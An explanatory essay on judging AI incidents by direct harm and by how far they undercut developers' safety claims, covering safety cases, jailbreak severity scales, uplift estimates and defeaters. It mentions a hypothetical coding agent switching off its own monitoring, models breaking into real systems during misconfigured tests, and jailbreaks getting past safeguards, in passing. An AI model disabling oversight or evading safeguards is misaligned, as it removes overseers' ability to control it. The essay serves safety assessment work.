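# How much harm an AI incident caused and how much it undermines safety claims

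## Two questions to ask about any AI incident

An AI incident is a failure of an AI system or of a measure meant to keep it safe. The people who deal with it need to know how much damage it did and whether their reasons for thinking the system safe still hold. An incident can be serious in one of these respects but not the other. A failure that hurts nobody may show that a developer was wrong about its own product, while a death may result from a kind of failure that the developer and the regulator had expected, counted and accepted before the system went into use.

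*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a small hypothetical example. Someone posts a jailbreak (a way of wording a request so that a chatbot answers what it should refuse) on social media. An incident response team then consults the safety case, a document the developer wrote when it released the system, giving its reasons for thinking the system safe enough. The safety case may already allow for jailbreaks of this kind, and it helps the team decide whether the existing safeguards suffice or need improvement. This review is worth doing even if nobody has yet used the jailbreak to cause harm.

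### Safety claims and safety cases

A safety claim is a statement about a system or its developer that has to be true for the system to count as safe enough. Examples are "the chatbot refuses to help with malware", which is about the system, and "two engineers check every update before release", which is about the developer.

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that people can use its system safely enough for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal start to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers in energy and transport used to vouch for a design by showing that it followed the rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, since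 a developer could follow the rules without ever assessing the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

A safety threshold can be numerical. In a sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, a system poses unacceptable risk if, each year, it has at least a one in ten million chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Nobody can directly test the claim that a system is below this threshold, so the developer splits it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support or undermine it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) calls this step decomposition. The resulting claims form a tree.

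Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out such a tree for an imaginary AI assistant that could do real harm if it had no safeguards. They leave the type of risk open. With cyber attacks filled in, and with the kind of evidence that a developer might offer, the top of the tree looks like this:

- Top claim: the assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale cyber attacks above a fixed threshold.
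  - Sub-claim 1: the assistant could raise that risk only by helping novices to write computer viruses. Evidence: experts' study of the possible routes to harm, and tests of what the model can do.
  - Sub-claim 2: while the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, such help will not push the risk over the threshold. Evidence: trial attacks on the safeguards, and an estimate of the risk that follows from the results.
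  - Sub-claim 3: the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is in use. Evidence: further trial attacks after release, and records of how fast the developer closes the holes.

In the original, eleven smaller claims support sub-claim 2, and producing the evidence for them takes some work. Experts first write a set of harmful requests. A red team, made up of people the developer rewards for getting past the safeguards, then tries to get answers to them. The developer records how many answers each member gets and how many hours they spend, and adds time for the account bans a real attacker would face. It then compares the total with the time a novice would be willing to spend, where a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. This gives an estimate of uplift, which is how much risk the assistant adds to what people could already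 do without it. If getting past the safeguards takes longer than the assistant's help would save, a novice has little reason to try.

A jailbreak posted on social media undermines this calculation, because a novice can now copy a working prompt, whereas the red team had to find its own. The top claim may still hold, since one of the eleven smaller claims is that the developer will bring the risk back down within a set period (a month in the example) of seeing it climb towards the threshold. The imaginary developer also retrains its models every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. If the prompt stops working within a day or two, the safety case still holds, because it allowed for such an event, but if the prompt still works six weeks later, the claim about timely correction is in doubt too.

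Real developers are some way from having trees this complete. Buhl and colleagues at the Security Institute admit that nobody yet knows how to write full and correct safety cases for the most advanced systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats them as an "aspirational north star". A company's safety claims exist even if nobody has drawn the tree, but an incident team will often have to gather them from the company's safety policy and test reports, or work out what the company must have assumed.

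### Incidents, near misses, safeguards and jailbreaks

Institutions disagree about what an incident is. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or damage to property. It classes events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes both harm and "near harm". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between an incident and a near miss among the field's unsettled questions.

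In the wider sense, an incident is any failure of an AI system or its safeguards, whether or not it causes harm. This meaning is more useful for learning from failures, because the narrow one leaves out events that discredit a safety claim without hurting anyone. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, an AI agent might delete a hospital's patient records, and a technician might restore them from a backup before the morning shift.

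Banks and airlines routinely collect near misses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organisations that use AI to do the same, and to treat near misses as data about the health of the whole deployment. Many now treat them as users' anecdotes, and Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting them as data. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so it is not unusual for a team to learn of a jailbreak from social media.

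A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to stop a model from doing or enabling harm. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer that trains its model to refuse harmful requests, checks users' identities, runs classifiers (smaller programs that screen each request and answer), bans repeat offenders and pays for reports of jailbreaks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added containment, describing how the company keeps models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, during research.

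A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, such as insults in a pirate's voice, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Clymer and colleagues set a strict standard for "universal". The jailbreak must be a recipe, simple enough for a machine or an unskilled person to apply, that turns any question into a prompt that gets the same answer an unrestricted model would give.

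Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place.

### What damage did it do, and which claim is now less credible?

The first question is what damage the incident did, which is its direct harm. The second is which safety claim the incident makes less credible, and by how much. How strongly an incident counts against a particular claim is its evidential weight, which is separate from the damage it did.

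Risk researchers encountered this distinction long before AI developers did. Some had proposed measuring an accident's harm to society as the number of deaths, *N*, raised to a power α. If α is 1, ten accidents that kill ten people each count the same as one accident that kills a hundred. If α is 2, the single large accident counts as 10,000 units of harm and the ten small ones as 1,000 in total. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, a 1984 paper, rejects this formula for every value of α, partly because accidents also signal future trouble, which the number of deaths doesn't measure.

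An incident can even count against a safety claim about a system that was not involved in it. Google DeepMind published a safety case to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind assumed that humans under a company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites two earlier accidents as evidence against that assumption. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.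 In each case, a single change caused the harm without anyone needing stealth, because it went through the normal channels and the normal checks missed it.

This argument relies mostly on the CrowdStrike case, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. They define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least a hundred deaths, or thousands of casualties. Both events were also mistakes, while DeepMind was concerned with sabotage. Still, a saboteur with the same access could have done the same damage, so the premise is weaker than it looked, although Gemini had harmed no one.

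Direct harm and evidential weight can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. The examples in the table are inventions.

| Direct harm | Evidential weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A shop's chatbot gives the wrong closing time, as its developer had warned it sometimes would, and a customer makes a wasted trip. |
| Low | High | A coding agent switches off its own monitoring and then finishes a harmless task, although its developer had claimed that no agent could reach the controls. |
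| High | Low | A screening tool misses a tumour and the patient dies, while the tool's rate of misses stays within the limit that the hospital and its regulator had accepted. |
| High | High | A novice shuts down a hospital's network with a virus that a chatbot wrote, although the developer had claimed that its safeguards would prevent exactly that. |

Both measures are matters of degree, and the table is only a first sorting. How strongly an incident counts as evidence also depends on which safety claim is being tested. The missed tumour is weak evidence against the claim that the tool misses no more than a certain share of cases. But if the hospital had also claimed that a radiologist looks at every scan, and the inquiry finds that nobody looked at this one, the same death is strong evidence against that second claim. To place an event like this in the table, one has to know what the hospital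 claimed, and whether it accepted the risk in advance or only said afterwards that it had.

Repetition also affects the two measures differently. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs should count as one incident or many. For direct harm, every recurrence matters because each may have its own victims. For evidential weight, the first confirmed case of a jailbreak matters most, and the hundredth person to paste the same prompt on the same afternoon adds very little. A case that turns up a month after the supposed repair adds new evidence, because it bears on whether the repair worked.

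### The responses at stake

Five kinds of response may follow an incident, and an organisation may need all of them or only one.

A response to an incident can help the victims with medical care, compensation, or a warning to people who do not yet know that the failure affected them. It can also contain the failure, keeping it from spreading while the cause is still unclear. For example, engineers can block a prompt that is circulating, close the accounts of people who abuse it, or disconnect an agent from the network. Finally, it can repair the system to prevent the failure from recurring. Containment may take minutes, but repair can take far longer, particularly when a patch blocks a widely known prompt but similar prompts still work.

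The organisation can also revise the safety case. It may withdraw a claim, replace it with a more modest one, or look for new evidence to support the original claim. Safety engineers consider this routine maintenance. Feakins and colleagues stress that a system should have a safety case from the start of development until its retirement, and they criticise much of the work on AI for focusing on release. A revision can matter to people who never use the failed system, for instance when a company relies on the same test or safeguard for its next model.

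Finally, the organisation or a regulator can suspend the system for some or all users. In the procedure Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer acts before the estimated risk crosses the threshold, normally by strengthening the faulty safeguard and only in an extreme case by restricting access to the assistant. Suspension stops further harm from the system while it lasts, but also takes the system away from everyone who was using it well.

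## Direct harm, potential harm and the difference a system made

The "damage" of an AI incident can refer to three quantities. Direct harm is the damage already done. Potential harm is the damage the same failure could cause if it happened again in worse circumstances. The difference the system made is the part of the damage that would not have happened without the system.

Suppose a chatbot writes a program that encrypts other people's files, although it should refuse, and an extortionist uses the program on a dental clinic. The clinic pays no ransom, but restoring its records and cancelling appointments costs it $40,000, which is the direct harm. If the extortionist would otherwise have bought a similar program online and done $30,000 of damage with it, the chatbot made a difference of $10,000. The potential harm may be far larger than either figure, because the next person to get such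 a program from the chatbot might use it on a hospital.

Each of these quantities can change without the others. With a good backup, the clinic would have lost only an afternoon's work, but the potential harm would be the same because the chatbot would still write the program for the next person who asked. If nobody had been selling such programs, the difference the chatbot made would have been the full $40,000, but the clinic's bill would have been the same. Over many cases, the difference can even be negative. A screening tool that misses some tumours still reduces deaths if the radiologists it replaced missed more.

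Investigators can count direct harm, at least where victims come forward, but they have to estimate potential harm and the difference the system made. To estimate potential harm, they must decide how much worse than the actual circumstances their hypothetical ones may be, since almost any failure leads to catastrophe in some imaginable chain of events. A sensible limit is to consider only circumstances that are plausible given existing users, attackers and installations. To estimate the difference the system made, they need a baseline, which is an account of what would have happened without it.

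### Uplift and the choice of baseline

For misuse, the same comparison can be made in advance by estimating uplift, which is how much more a model lets a person do than other available tools already allow. A clear explanation may give a novice uplift, and an expert who doesn't need the explanation may still get uplift just from working faster.

An analyst can convert uplift into expected harm with four numbers: how many attackers there are, how many attacks each launches in a year, what share of the attacks succeed, and what a successful attack costs the victim. Suppose that without the model 100 attackers launch two attacks each, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected harm is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $2 million a year. If the model draws in 50 more attackers, lets each attacker launch three attacks and raises the success rate to 6%, the expected harm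 rises to 150 × 3 × 0.06 × $200,000, or $5.4 million. The model adds $3.4 million a year, even though each successful attack costs the same as before.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as "available". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the choice of baseline as an open question in its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). One difficulty is whether to include other AI models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety non-profit FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. If other models count, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds only the help it can give beyond what an attacker could already get from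 Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

That comparison is reasonable for a developer deciding which vulnerability to fix first. But if every company's model provides the same dangerous help, then by that measure no single company's failure makes any difference, even though the failures together may make a large one. A regulator concerned with the whole industry would also want to know what attackers could do without any AI model.

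### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

In early July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. The month before, a reported jailbreak had led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had first outlined the scale in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners in the work. Anthropic wants developers and governments to use the scale as a common vocabulary.

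An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, do as well | The output is at an expert's level or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
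| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Anthropic also calls uplift "capability gain". A jailbreak that scores zero on this axis is rated CJS-0, or "informational", regardless of the other axes. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines the jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Levels CJS-1 to CJS-4 are called low, medium, high and critical, and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below.

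Adding scores makes sense if each point stands for a multiple of the underlying quantity, as on an earthquake scale, because adding points then amounts to multiplying the quantities, as in the calculation of expected harm above. Unlike a product, however, a sum does not become zero when one of its terms is zero, so the scale needs a separate rule for zero capability gain. Without that rule, a widely known prompt that worked at once on dozens of tasks would get a high rating even if it produced nothing beyond what a search engine finds. A zero for discoverability does not end the scoring, which is sensible because a secret technique can leak.

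Two of the axes measure different kinds of skill. Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponization is about expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak that only a very experienced prompter can reproduce, but that produces attacks that would impress a professional hacker, scores high on capability gain and low on ease. Unreliable output lowers capability gain because the attacker then needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace. For example, if a model writes ten attack programs and only one works, the attacker has to know enough about hacking to pick it out.

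The computed level is a floor. Assessors may raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software.
- Nobody can fix the problem soon.
- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other open findings.

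Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection (an old way of attacking websites by entering database commands in a form) is rated CJS-0 because the demonstration comes from common tutorials.

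The floor prevents a developer from lowering an inconvenient total, but the developer can still dispute the scores that go into it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* draws on Gleave's experience as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Gleave reports that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe a finding is and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Capability gain leaves the most room for dispute because it depends on which other tools the assessor picks for comparison.

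### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the effect of the baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a software component that applications use to record events. According to *Log4shell*, the flaw became known in December 2021 and allowed specially crafted text to make Log4j contact an outside server and run a program from it. An attacker only had to get the text into something the application recorded, such as a search box entry.

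If someone jailbreaks an AI model and it finds Log4Shell, the severity of the jailbreak depends on when this happens, even though the model does the same thing each time. In December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw, the capability gain would be large and the jailbreak severe. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops, and the finding is CJS-0.

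The example also shows why assessors need the freedom to raise a level. A technique that finds only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, however serious the vulnerability is. A jailbreak that revealed only Log4Shell in 2021 would have received that zero, even though Anthropic lists a new, critical flaw in widely used software as a reason for a higher rating.

The flaw has not become less severe. Rapid7's *CVE-2021-44228 (Log4Shell)* gives it 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. A server that nobody has updated since 2021 is still exposed. Unlike CVSS, which rates how bad the flaw is, CJS rates how much a jailbroken model adds to an attacker's chances of finding and using it.

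A CJS rating therefore needs a date. It will often fall as other tools improve, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that an advanced capability today may become common defensive practice later. A rating can also rise. For example, a jailbreak that a trusted researcher reports in confidence scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score once someone posts it online.

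### Potential harm is not evidential weight

CJS estimates potential harm. Its four axes don't record whether anyone has used the jailbreak or been harmed by it, or what the developer had claimed about its safeguards. A finding rated "informational" can therefore still refute a safety claim.

Anthropic lets Fable 5 look for software flaws that other models can find, but says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Suppose a new jailbreak gets Fable 5 to write an exploit for Log4Shell. Attackers have had such exploits for years, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. But Fable 5 has still done something Anthropic said it blocks, which would disprove a claim that the safeguards stop every such request and be much weaker evidence against a claim that they stop nearly all of them.

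An incident with a high rating may not contradict a developer's claims. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic writes that probably no model can ever be fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that it expects people to find some harmful ones. A dangerous jailbreak that works on a few tasks would be urgent but consistent with that forecast.

CJS has a good reason to leave out evidential weight: Anthropic designed the scale for triage, the sorting of reports by urgency. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures for the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed the severity. An engineer who gets a report overnight needs to know whether attackers can do serious damage within hours. Working out which claims in the safety case have failed takes longer, often needs other people, and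 can usually wait a few days. A single score for harm and evidential weight could also give a harmless but embarrassing finding the same priority as a dangerous one.

This reply is convincing as long as somebody does the second job. A busy team may take "informational" to mean that no action is needed, and the people who maintain the safety case may then never hear of the finding. The developer can avoid this by sending them every confirmed bypass, including those at CJS-0, and naming the claim each one affects.

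### Criticism and later proposals

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a software security newsletter, welcomes the scale but objects that it ignores where the model is in use. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. The article notes that for years the US government set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker could reach it. It also cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a procedure that considers more of the circumstances.

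The objection is sound, because potential harm depends on what the model can reach. But a developer receiving a report cannot know what every customer has connected to its model. Customers would have to make a second assessment themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects most of them to skip it, as happened with CVSS.

Four days before Anthropic's first outline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed a different set of axes. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) would rate a jailbreak by its universality, its depth, what it unlocks and how far it has spread. Universality here extends across subjects, so a prompt that works for both hacking and biological weapons rates higher than one that works only for hacking. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in CJS, is how long a jailbreak keeps working, from a single question and answer to a long conversation or autonomous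 task. Depth matters more as people hand whole projects to agents.

The two proposals also differ over who should do the rating. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer it to be run by an organisation such as OWASP, a security group with its own scoring project for AI. The newsletter's author and some people from Anthropic are founding members of that project. CNAS wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. The developer whose safeguards failed would then no longer choose the baseline.

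Later work has also come from the industry. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, so it resembles Anthropic's draft. The objection about ownership also applies to it, because the Forum's members are AI developers.

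### Harm whose cause is in dispute

Before an incident can count for or against an AI system, investigators have to establish whether the system's output played any part in the harm, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and which component or person failed.

Good records make this much easier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The tests' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is normal in such tests, so the break-ins don't show how well those safeguards work. They are evidence of faults in how the testers set up and checked the tests, and of how Claude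 behaves when its instructions describe the targets as simulated. Anthropic could separate these questions because it had transcripts of what the models did. It also searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases.

The public has no such record of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children during the war that began in February 2026. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that includes AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.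 The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

Each explanation would discredit a different claim. If the intelligence was out of date, the people responsible for updating it failed, and better software might have made the same mistake. If the software selected the school despite correct data, the strike counts against claims about its accuracy. If officers approved the target without making the required checks, the strike counts against a process claim, which is a claim about how people do safety work. More than one of these explanations may be true. The number of dead is the same in every case, so we cannot tell from it which claim failed. The strike is weak evidence about the software until an inquiry establishes the cause.

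## What it takes for an incident to refute a safety claim

Whether an incident refutes a safety claim depends on the wording of the claim as much as on what happened. If a developer claims that its chatbot never writes malware, one virus from the chatbot refutes that claim. But the same virus may be consistent with a claim that the chatbot writes malware less than once in a million requests.

### Five forms of claim

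Most safety claims take one of five forms. The examples in the table are inventions.

| Form | Claim | Incident that refutes it | Incident that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | The chatbot never writes working malware. | One user gets one working virus. | A user gets a program that looks like a virus but cannot run. |
| Rate | The chatbot answers fewer than one in a million harmful requests. | It answers 400 of the ten million harmful requests it receives in a year. | It answers 4 of the ten million. |
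| Comparison | A jailbroken chatbot gives attackers no more uplift than existing tools. | It finds a serious software flaw that every other available tool misses. | It finds a flaw that free scanners also find. |
| Process | Two engineers review every update before release. | An engineer releases an update alone, and it works perfectly. | Two engineers review an update but miss a bug that shuts down a customer's business. |
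| Response | The developer finds and closes every bypass within seven days of its first use. | A bypass that nobody has abused still works after twenty days. | Thieves abuse a new bypass at once, and the developer closes it the next morning. |

In the last two rows, the incident that refutes the claim hurts nobody, while the other does real damage without refuting it. The bug that the reviewers missed does count against a different claim, that two reviewers are enough to catch serious bugs.

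A claim without exceptions is the easiest to refute, so a careful developer rarely makes one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between how much a claim rules out and how easy it is to support. A developer can claim that its system poses no cyber risk at all, but its argument will probably be weak. It can more easily support a claim that the chance of harm above a stated size is below a stated percentage.

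A claim about how often a model misbehaves needs a defined set of cases. In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025), the developer of Grok, set two limits that a model had to meet before release. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. One answered question about a nerve agent would not show that a model had exceeded the first limit, and the second is so loose that a model could lie in 49% of the tests and pass.

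xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) shows how much the choice of cases matters. In chat, the model's violation rate on harmful requests was at most 2%, even when testers used jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, which tests models working as agents, it was 30%. That is six times the limit of 1 in 20, but it does not refute xAI's claim, because AgentHarm is a different set of requests. It would refute a claim that Grok goes along with fewer than 1 in 20 harmful requests in any setting.

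Even a well-defined rate can hide a serious weakness. If one user in a million has a jailbreak that works every time, the failure rate across all users stays tiny, but the safeguards never stop that user.

Testing a claim that a model gives "no more uplift than existing tools" requires trying those tools. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes a demonstration in which a jailbreak got Claude Fable 5 to identify a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic found that other public models could also discover them without a jailbreak. If that finding is right, the demonstration is consistent with the claim.

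Whether an incident refutes a response claim depends heavily on when the time limit starts. The one-month limit promised in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues starts when the developer *identifies* the risk. If criminals secretly use a bypass for half a year before the developer identifies the risk, that does not refute the promise. The claim in the table is stronger because its time limit starts at first use, but it is also harder to check, since the developer may never learn when that was.

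### Attacking the claim, the evidence or the step between them

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and often word it as an "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small drone: the battery has enough charge to complete the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated.

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) distinguishes three kinds of defeater by what they attack. Suppose a developer claims that novices cannot get a working virus from its assistant, and cites as evidence a red team that tried for 2,000 hours and failed.

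- A **rebutting** defeater attacks the claim. A student with no training gets a working virus from the assistant.
- An **undermining** defeater attacks the evidence. An audit finds that the testing software was broken for most of the 2,000 hours, so the red team's requests never reached the assistant.
- An **undercutting** defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. The red team did try for 2,000 hours and fail, but only in the chat window, and customers also use the assistant as an agent. The gap between Grok's results in chat and on AgentHarm suggests how much this can matter.

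Not all papers use these terms the same way. Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* uses them as Goodenough does, but *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which presents a method for building safety cases, uses "undercutting" for evidence that is too weak to justify the claim.

Of the three, only a rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. After the audit, novices may still be unable to get a virus, but nobody has good evidence of this. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) therefore let a claim be true, false or "unsupported". They add that the difference between false and unsupported can disappear, depending on how the claim is worded. Losing the evidence leaves open whether "the assistant is safe", but it has much the same effect as a refutation if the claim is "we have shown that the assistant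 is safe". Because the burden of proof lies with the developer, an incident that destroys the argument can be reason enough to act.

A defeater can itself be mistaken. The student's virus may turn out not to run, or may have come from another model. Goodenough says a developer can respond to evidence against a claim by showing that the evidence is wrong, fixing the system, restricting the claim, or living with less confidence in it. Bloomfield and colleagues also allow the developer to accept a confirmed flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough.

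The person who reports a failure has to be precise too. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to document defeaters, or challenges to a safety claim, cites the argument that nobody can falsify a challenge without a defined scope. For example, engineers can't test the claim "Someone has jailbroken the assistant" until they know which version, safeguard and requests it concerns. Without those details, they may dismiss a real failure or assume that a local one affects the whole system.

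### Safety performance indicators

Somebody has to keep measuring a rate to notice that a claim about it has become false. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires developers to do this with safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard defines an indicator as a "metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim" within the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim tied to it counts as false, and the developer has to find the cause and correct the safety case, the system or both.

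For example, a developer might claim that its classifier misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. Each week it sends 10,000 known harmful requests through the live classifier and counts the misses. If 40 get through, the claim has failed, even though the requests came from the developer's own staff and nobody was in danger.

A single incident does not always refute a safety claim. Suppose a robotaxi company allows for one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres. When one of its cars has such an incident, the company has to look at the whole fleet's record to tell whether its claim has failed. One incident in the last 100 million kilometres may be the one it allowed for, while a run of them means that the claim is wrong. How many it takes is a statistical question. The company can defend its claim this way only if it set the allowed rate beforehand, since otherwise it could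 call any number of incidents expected. If the claim allows no incidents at all, the first one refutes it.

Ratiu and colleagues note that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, because an indicator catches only some of the ways a claim can fail. The 10,000 test requests may not include a new jailbreak, so a developer cannot answer a confirmed bypass by pointing to good weekly figures. Ratiu and colleagues also suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If the system causes a loss and no indicator lower in the tree gave warning, the set of indicators was inadequate. Such an incident counts against the developer's monitoring as well as the part that failed.

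UL 4600 also requires some indicators that give warning before a loss, not just indicators that count past losses. One example is a count of unexpected fail-safe activations. A chatbot's developer could similarly count how many harmful answers the last classifier blocks. If the number rises sharply, the earlier safeguards are getting weaker, even though no harmful answer has reached a user yet.

### From a failed sub-claim to the top claim

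When a sub-claim is false, the claim above it loses support but may still be true. Similarly, a day without rain does not prove that the street is dry, because someone may have washed it. Bloomfield and colleagues note that it would be a logical fallacy to conclude that the parent claim is false, so they mark it "unsupported" and pass that mark up the tree to the top claim, where it stays until somebody repairs the argument.

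An incident that undermines one part of a safety case can greatly reduce confidence in the whole. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of them necessary, and found that 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If an incident cuts confidence in one part to 80%, confidence in the whole falls to about 77%. This calculation assumes that every part is necessary and that the parts are independent, so it is too pessimistic when safeguards are redundant and too optimistic when parts share weaknesses.

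Two safeguards are redundant if either is enough on its own. Fable 5, for example, can refuse a request in conversation, and a separate classifier blocks the most dangerous categories. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* notes that a prompt may get past the refusal without getting past the classifier. Such a prompt would refute the claim that the model itself always refuses, but not the claim that no dangerous answer reaches the user.

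A developer that relies on redundancy has to argue for it in advance. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a system with two redundant parts, A and B. Because nobody knows in advance which part will fail, the developer has to show that the system is safe with A alone, with B alone, and with both, since two working parts can interfere with each other. If the safety case covers the case where only the classifier works, the top claim can still hold when the model's refusals fail. If it doesn't, "the classifier would have caught it" is a new claim that still needs evidence.

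Losing one of two redundant safeguards also makes failures more common. Suppose the model fails to refuse 1 harmful request in 100, and the classifier misses 1 in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. A jailbreak that removes the model's refusals entirely raises this to 1 in 100. The top claim is now false if its limit was 1 in 1,000, but still true if its limit was 1 in 100.

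A shared weakness can have the same effect without disabling either safeguard. If the model and the classifier both fail on requests written in a certain cipher, the same 1 request in 100 may get past both, in which case the figure of 1 in 10,000 was wrong from the start. The developer is justified in multiplying the two failure rates only if it has shown that the safeguards fail on different requests.

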